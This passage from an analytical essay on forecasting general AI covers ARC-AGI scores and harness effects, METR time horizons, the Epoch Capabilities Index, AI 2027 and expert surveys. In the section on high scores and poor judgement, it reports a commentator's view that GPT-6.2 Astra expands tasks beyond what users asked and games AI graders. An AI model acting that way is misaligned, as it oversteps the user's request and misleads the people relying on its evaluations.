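The right rule therefore depends on the definition of general AI. Under Hassabis's definition, the weakest essential ability decides the result, as it did for the readiness ratings. For a definition based on a share of paid work, an average weighted by how often jobs use each ability makes more sense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the strict reading to the "well-educated adult" and concludes that the systems scored in 2025 fail because they don't match people across the whole profile. It also finds the profile itself limited,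 because it covers many domains but doesn't require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions.

### Puzzles that people find easy

The ARC-AGI series tests how efficiently a solver acquires new skills. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 and argued that this efficiency is what intelligence is. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts and no partial credit. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that AI systems stayed below 20% until 2024. OpenAI's o3 then did much better by computing for a long time on each puzzle, at a cost of about $4,500 per puzzle. By February 2026 the best system had passed 96% for about $7 per puzzle.

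*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the format but made the puzzles harder, mostly by requiring several rules at once. o3 scored about 4% on them, according to The Decoder. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a harness that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to *Schema* (2026), a player that takes more actions than the human baseline on a level loses credit in proportion to the square of the ratio, so taking twice as many actions earns about a quarter of the credit. A score of 30% could therefore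 mean finishing every level with 1.8 times the human number of actions, or failing most of them.

In the spring, the leading models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the day OpenAI released it in September.

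### Two scores on one day

Both scores are for the same model on the same games, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the harnesses were different. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

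| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, using the adapter with reasoning switched off, beat its own best Standard result by 34 points. TNW also corrected a widespread comparison, repeated in its own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had used the generic harness.

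OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. It has since decided to report both results.

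Putting the results together lets us roughly separate the model from its software:

| Model | Games | Generic harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | semi-private | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The better harness added 25 points for Sol and 37 for GPT-6 Astra. Going from Sol to Astra added 49 points with the generic harness and 62 with the better one. So the model seems to matter more, although the better harness did triple Sol's score. The public games were easier for Sol than the semi-private ones (13.3% against 7.8%), so the table probably understates how much the model improved. However, Strands Agents, which makes a harness, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its product. ARC Prize hasn't verified this, but if it holds up, an older model already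 had most of the ability and lacked only the right software.

ARC Prize and OpenAI are answering different questions. People don't forget their reasoning after each move, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison between a person and a complete system. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes, and current systems don't yet meet that standard. The adapter result gives limited support to the claim that the parts exist. Engineers have solved the problem of keeping track of reasoning during a game, but keeping a skill for months is a different problem, which the adapter doesn't solve.

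### How fast a hard test fills up

FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research institute Epoch AI, contains research-level mathematics problems that are hard for nearly everyone. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Agentic Phenomenology's news digest *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) reported a score of 35.4% for GPT-5.5 in the spring. In June, Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% and later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

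| Test | Launch | Early scores | Later score | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | below 20% until 2024 | over 96%, February 2026 | about 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 4% | 92.5%, July 2026 | 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | below 1% | 99.9%, September 2026 | under 6 months |

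The shrinking times don't measure how fast AI is improving, because test designers now aim just beyond what current models can do and companies work hard on any test that gets attention. Even so, a low score on a new test is only weak evidence that the ability is years away. In early 2026 Vahdati and colleagues wrote that falling scores from one ARC version to the next showed "fundamental limitations", and they listed interactive learning among the unsolved problems. Seven months later Astra got a nearly perfect score on the interactive games.

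### What to check before trusting a comparison

Comparisons between AI and people depend on who took the test. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of its puzzles and games, meaning that at least one person solved each of them. The average individual scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2. AI passed that average between December 2025 and February 2026, while charts still showed it far below a human line at 100%. Vahdati and colleagues also confuse the two figures when they write that people maintain near-perfect accuracy, although their own survey includes the 60% average. On the first version of the test, two people scored 97% and 98%, but online workers averaged 77% on a different set of its puzzles.

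About 500 members of the public played the ARC-AGI-3 games in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says they got $115–140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, with one attempt per game and a 30-minute cutoff. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. If only four of ten people finish a level, the other six don't count, so the baseline describes better-than-average players. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but 48% is plausible given how the scoring works. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, which surprised ARC Prize, whose staff had expected people to remain more efficient.

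A comparison should also check whether the system could have seen the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on hidden puzzles for this reason, but systems can still practise the format. The winners of its 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, even though the puzzles are meant to test how people cope with unfamiliar problems. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or asking similar new ones to see whether the score drops.

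A high score is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that wins all 55 games in the semi-private set could still fail up to about 5% of such games in the long run, at 95% confidence, so even a perfect result doesn't establish 99% reliability, the second of the nines that driverless cars needed. Repeated runs can also produce "wildly different results", according to DeepMind's paper. Astra's Standard scores are slight evidence of this, since it did much worse with a little reasoning than with none.

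Cost can reverse a comparison within weeks. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% works out to about $340 a game, while a human tester cost under $18 including the bonus. ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2, which thezvi quoted in November, work out to about $75 a game for Astra and $27 for the smaller Sol, which scored 98.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, AI systems are already far cheaper than people, at $0.50 a puzzle compared with about $17 for a human panel.

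Finally, the comparison depends on how much the test resembles the work. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. According to DeepMind's paper, tests of cognitive ability can't replace trials of the actual job.

### High scores and poor judgement

ARC Prize's *Results* of 20 November list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. Yet thezvi wrote in the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He found that it tended to expand tasks beyond what the user had asked for, and that it was good at producing whatever an AI grader would reward. If he is right about the graders, benchmarks marked by a model may overstate how useful Astra is. The ARC games don't have this problem, because their rules determine who wins.

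Every, a company whose 30 staff try new models on their own writing, design and coding, said nobody on its team loved Astra 6.2. The company called the model a step back for writing and said it stopped too early when building complete programs. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". Other users were delighted, especially with difficult proofs, and one said Astra finished a mathematics project they had spent two months on with another model. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, but they fit an uneven profile, since the praise is mostly for problems with a clear right answer and the complaints are mostly about work that depends on what somebody wants. One benchmark result doesn't fit this profile, because Astra scored 37.6%, four times the previous best, on a measure of whether models ask permission before acting and protect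 personal data.

Optimists reply that the gaps critics name keep closing, and they have good evidence for this. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gave the example that the best models couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a Pokémon game using only the images on the screen. Models have also closed gaps in abstract puzzles, unfamiliar games and efficient exploration. Anyone who now names a task with a clear score should expect a machine to manage it within a year or two, unless they can explain why that task is different.

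The gaps that closed were mostly in puzzles and games, the kind of task Patel says labs can let thousands of copies of a model practise on. Scores for long-term memory storage were zero in both 2023 and 2025, and by late 2026 researchers had only small demonstrations of lasting learning. thezvi suggests that AI systems may even have got worse at judging what a person wants.

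## Projecting from measured trends

To estimate when general AI will arrive, forecasters need a measure they can repeat on successive models, because comparing AI with people at a single point in time doesn't give a date. They also need a reason to expect the measure's past growth to continue. The measure they use most is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR proposed in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

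### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, started by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. They then ran models on the same tasks. The tasks involve software and reasoning, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports that the time people need strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The researchers fit a curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time, which amounts to this:

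$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (the 50% horizon), and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These imply a $b$ of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. On the same curve, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds, and it would have a 17% chance of finishing a job that takes a month. The 17% estimate is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond the tasks that METR timed.

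The horizon describes how long people take to do a task, and a model may finish it much faster. In its summary of GPT-6, Huxiu described the figures of 12 hours and 70 minutes as time spent working independently. Those figures match METR's values for Opus 4.6, which came out seven months before GPT-6 Astra.

### Seven months, four months or 89 days

METR's estimates start at 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. They reach 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 3.6 hours for GPT-5 that August. The table continues the series with figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied from METR's data in October 2026, plus the results for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's chart.

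| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

(Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the last 80% figure at 4 hours.) The 50% and 80% horizons don't always rise together. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely moved. The 80% horizon then more than doubled with Mythos Preview. The series also has gaps because METR has limited capacity and skips some releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

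The horizon's estimated doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts. METR first estimated seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and gave much shorter times for recent years. Later estimates fall in between. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives 4 to 4.5 months.

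| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, first estimate | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| since 2019, January 2026 estimate | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023, January 2026 estimate | 131 days | 7 times |
| since 2024, January 2026 estimate | 89 days | 17 times |
| later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 8 times |

Some of the speed of progress since 2024 may come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models were crossing this easy stretch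 in 2024, when the 89-day trend begins.

But the pace stayed high afterward. The time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in about a year, doubling every 3.3 months. Given the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone, the true doubling time could be anywhere from two to five months. So the acceleration looks real, but the 89-day figure is a poor choice for a long projection.

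*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning, which improved models' coding and mathematics, becomes harder to scale up as it takes a larger share of the training budget. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total budget by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by five and a half if it starts at half. It is hard to tell whether the slowdown has started, because METR's tasks became too easy to measure further progress at about the time the slowdown was expected.

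### Why the scale gives out at 16 hours

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, few results are left to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, which is its horizon. If ten tasks of about that length determined the estimate, completing six instead of five would nearly double the horizon of a model whose success rate falls as slowly with task length as that of Opus 4.6. This is why METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. In June it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that they weren't robust.

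The human times are uncertain too, because METR averages only the successful attempts and uses an estimate where nobody finished a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

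The slope could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the trend would understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were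 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, some ten times the horizon of Mythos Preview. Reaching it takes 3.4 doublings, because $\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$. At four months each, that is about 14 months, and at seven months each it is about 24. Starting instead from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours takes between 5.7 and 5.8 doublings, or about 23 months at four months each. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, gives these dates:

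| Starting point | 89 days | 4 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | August 2027 | February 2028 | July 2029 |

Every input to this projection involves an assumption. Sixteen hours is a lower bound, so the dates based on it could be too late. Using a fixed doubling time assumes that companies keep finding improvements at the same rate, including improvements that depend on new methods. The 80% projection uses a doubling time that comes mostly from 50% horizons, although 80% and 50% horizons haven't always grown at the same rate. The target is a month-long task like those in METR's set, with clear instructions and a result that somebody can score, which is different from a month of work in an ordinary job.

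Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays the projected date by about nine months at the four-month pace. Using real work as the starting point changes the date much more.

### The same trend on real work

The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

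These figures allow a rough estimate of the trend on real work. If we treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit a curve like METR's, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, close to METR's pace but from a much lower level. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, especially at task lengths well outside both bands, and researchers may have handed over harder jobs as the agents improved. Still, agents seem to be improving quickly at completing long tasks some of the time, and much more slowly at completing shorter ones reliably.

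Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the full data. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Using the models' scores on a general index of ability, he finds that METR's scale would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap was expected. METR times skilled programmers who may be new to the material, and a specialist in the field can sometimes finish the same task ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies here, the remaining gap is three- to fourfold, or about eight months of progress at one doubling every four months. But estimating when AI could replace the specialist still requires the real-work figure. Getting from 16 minutes to a month takes 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI could do a month of OpenAI's own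 research work at 80% success in late 2029. If each takes seven months, it could do so in 2032. The date would be later than 2032 if the 80% horizon is growing as slowly as OpenAI's figures suggest.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index Naam used is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can still track progress after models near the maximum score on any single benchmark. The method, which comes from educational testing, assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, using the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. If scores on that benchmark rise fairly gradually with ability, a model 10 points stronger might score 73% and one 10 points weaker 27%. Models that took different tests can then be compared on the same scale,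 provided that enough tests overlap.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024.

A point on the index has no direct meaning in human terms. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as Celsius set his by the freezing and boiling points of water. If Epoch doubled every number and adjusted the benchmarks to match, the index would predict the same benchmark scores, but progress would be 30 points a year instead of 15. No value on the scale represents an average adult, so no point on the trend line marks the arrival of general AI.

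Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, each five-point increase corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a gain of fifteen points a year would mean one doubling every four months. This agrees well with the direct measurements but doesn't independently support them, because the rule comes from the same models.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the deeper problem that a claim of accelerating progress needs a scale on which each unit always represents the same improvement, and nobody has one for AI. Scores can show which of two models is better without showing by how much. In the ECI, equal steps mean equal changes in the odds of passing test questions, but a step from 160 to 165 could matter far more or far less to an employer than one from 130 to 135.

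METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that scores on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If a doubling time of four months fell to two, the 3.4 doublings needed to reach a month-long task would take about seven months.

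METR itself is cautious about the figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the gain, growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Across all companies, the best public score has kept improving at its earlier pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that results from the public models alone can be read this way, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. The acceleration is plausible, but outsiders can't yet check it.

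Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all of which lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes them good targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work.

### How the AI Futures Project gets a date

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. The group has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

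Its first step is to estimate how long a horizon an AI would need to take over the programming at an AI company, allowing for the gap between test tasks and real work. The next is to project the trend to that length. As coding gets faster, research does too, so later doublings take less time. If half of research time is spent on coding and AI makes coding four times as fast, research takes 62.5% of the time it used to. A doubling that took four months then takes two and a half, if nothing else limits progress.

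Small changes in this feedback have large effects on the projected dates for distant targets. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the 3.4 doublings to a month-long task take 12 months instead of 14. A task that would take a person ten years is 10.3 doublings away. Reaching that length takes 41 months at a steady pace but only 27 with the feedback, and after 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon. No real system can do infinitely long tasks, so the formula must fail before then, but it can't be used to predict when.

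As a separate check, a forecaster can ask when AI companies' sales would match what people are paid for the work that general AI should be able to do. Sales of $100 billion a year that tripled annually would pass $10 trillion in a little over four years. But this assumes that sales keep tripling even as they grow a hundredfold. Sales could also reach that level without general AI, because customers may pay a great deal for systems that still need people to work alongside them.

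Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo wrote in November 2026 that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". By an intelligence explosion he means AI improving AI ever faster. He attached no probability to this statement. The article adds that even most people who worry about such risks expect the extreme ones to be a few years away.

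*AI 2027* has had mixed results so far. On a scale like METR's, its fast scenario projected that by late 2026 models would do tasks that take people months. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, roughly a tenth of the length in the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks models can do by more than a hundredfold. On research speed, however, thezvi puts METR's figure of a twofold speedup several months ahead of the scenario.

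These results are more consistent than they seem. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use models as assistants, and an assistant that does thousands of short tasks can speed up research even if it can't do a long task alone. The forecast was roughly right about the speed-up, but the speed-up happened in a different way from the one it described. This gives some support to the forecast's dates, but little to the assumption that models will be able to do long tasks independently on schedule.

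### Estimates based on the brain

Before anyone could measure horizons, forecasters based their projections on computing power. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy. She used the brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system that could transform the economy, then projected when someone could afford that much.

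Her lowest anchor was the computation a person performs in the first thirty years of life, which is about $10^{24}$ operations if the brain performs about $10^{15}$ a second. Her highest was all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, about $10^{41}$ operations. Because these anchors were 17 factors of ten apart, the result depended mostly on how much weight she gave each anchor. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because models had improved faster than she expected.

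GPT-4's training is thought to have used about 20 times Cotra's lowest anchor, the amount of computation in a human life. GPT-4 was not general AI by any strict definition, so passing that anchor was not enough with the methods of the time. Sarma and colleagues report that computation-based models were still in use in early 2026, with central estimates in the 2030s, and recommend that independent groups test their assumptions. Much of the debate has moved to direct measurements of what models can do. Cotra, who now works at METR, has also turned to these measurements. In November she wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", and called for far more and better evidence.

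### Whether the trend includes learning on the job

A trend can measure only the abilities that its tasks require. In METR's tasks, the model starts each task afresh, with instructions that contain or point to what it needs. Longer tasks require more planning and error correction, but not necessarily any lasting learning. An agent with access to the specification, the code and its own notes might finish a programming project in a day or two that would take a person a month, yet be no better at the next project. General AI in Hassabis's sense would have to learn an unfamiliar job and keep the skill, so models could reach a horizon of 167 hours in 2027 while continual learning remains unsolved.

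Optimists can answer that the trend has survived earlier obstacles that looked just as serious. OpenAI recently published a measure of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they are nearly three years apart. Over the same period METR's 50% horizon grew about 90-fold, because companies improved their models through later stages of training and by having them reason in writing before they answer. The straight line on METR's chart therefore already includes at least one major new method. Anyone who extends it is assuming that new methods will keep arriving at about the usual rate, which is more reasonable than assuming that old methods will keep working forever.

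Forecasts from trends have also underestimated the pace of progress. *Think Fast* measured models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete, when they don't write out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted a horizon above 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes already, though the estimate is rough because the model did so well on the tasks.

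This argument is a good answer to the claim that progress will stop at the next obstacle, but it is weaker for continual learning. Written reasoning directly improved performance on the tasks METR was measuring. If the time horizon had stalled, companies would have seen the problem and worked on it. But forgetting last month's work doesn't lower a model's performance on those tasks, so the horizon can keep rising even if nobody solves that problem. People who accept all of METR's measurements can therefore still disagree by many years about when general AI will arrive.

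Some results over the next year or so would help to settle which of them is right.

| What to watch | If the trend carries over to learning on the job | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A month of linked jobs, done by an agent with experience and by a fresh copy | the experienced agent's advantage grows with each new model | the advantage stays small while horizons keep doubling |
| Agents on OpenAI's research tasks | by October 2027 they complete about half of the 12-hour tasks | success levels off on the longer tasks |
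| Weak and strong kinds of work at OpenAI | the 25% for serving code catches up with the 79% for monitoring | the gap stays or widens |
| AI-designed evaluations at METR | METR's staff start using them | staff still reject them as coding improves |

The 12-hour figure comes from extending the five-month doubling time on OpenAI's tasks for another year. Sarma and colleagues suggest two larger milestones: AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise forecasts that put general AI far off. But a company could reach both with agents that retain nothing from earlier projects, so these milestones are better evidence about the speed of research than about lasting learning.

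The month of linked jobs is the most direct test, because an experienced agent can outperform an equally capable fresh copy only by using what it has kept from earlier jobs, not through more planning or better code. The test should also be run once without the harness's notes. If the experienced agent loses its advantage without them, engineers have found a workable substitute for lasting memory, which might satisfy a definition based on paid work. If it keeps its advantage, the model itself has learned.

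## Deciding how much weight expert forecasts deserve

Measured trends don't settle when general AI will arrive, so it makes sense to ask experts. How much weight their forecasts deserve depends on how well they have forecast AI before, exactly what they were asked, what they know, and what they stand to gain.

### The 2012 study and its correction

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some dating back to the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most common guess was that AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they counted as non-expert. They concluded that experts' predictions looked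 just like those of non-experts, and also like 15 predictions that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected roughly this result from research on expert judgment. Experts do well when they face similar problems again and again, can break them into parts, and soon find out whether they were right. Someone forecasting general AI in 2012 had almost none of these advantages. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and the data didn't support it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

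Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the comparison between experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and its "expert authority" category apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on an expert's opinion. That category held 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the study, and the other 33 had been counted as "non-experts". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

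Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were on both sides of the comparison, because each had relied on "expert authority" in at least one prediction and not in another. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were among the non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist whose 1970 quotation Minsky called "made up", was in the expert group.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions using better groups.

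| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| futurists | 47% | 20% |
| everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| all groups | 36% | 22% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the groups do seem to differ. People who had chosen to work on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put it 10 to 25 years away. The study's most quoted finding therefore no longer holds and can't be used as evidence that expertise is worthless, but the correction doesn't show that experts are accurate. The finding of wide disagreement still holds because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. The negative result about lifespans also holds, as does the preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "everyone else". The forecasts still resemble failed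 predictions, though 15 cases are too few to show much.

Published predictions come from people who chose to make them, while a survey can also reach people who would otherwise have kept quiet. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 67 computer scientists, whom AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) describes as "not especially optimistic". Those who expected adult human intelligence within 50 years, by 2022, were wrong. The 42% who said it would take longer have been right so far. Someone who relied on the famous quotations of that period would have done much worse than someone who read the survey.

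### What current surveys ask, and whom

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the fourth, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the details. In December 2024 the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. In the results, published in September 2026, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

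That forecast was already old when it was published. The researchers answered two months before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of an hour, and the best horizon has since grown at least sixteenfold. The survey paper also says its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where it found respondents.

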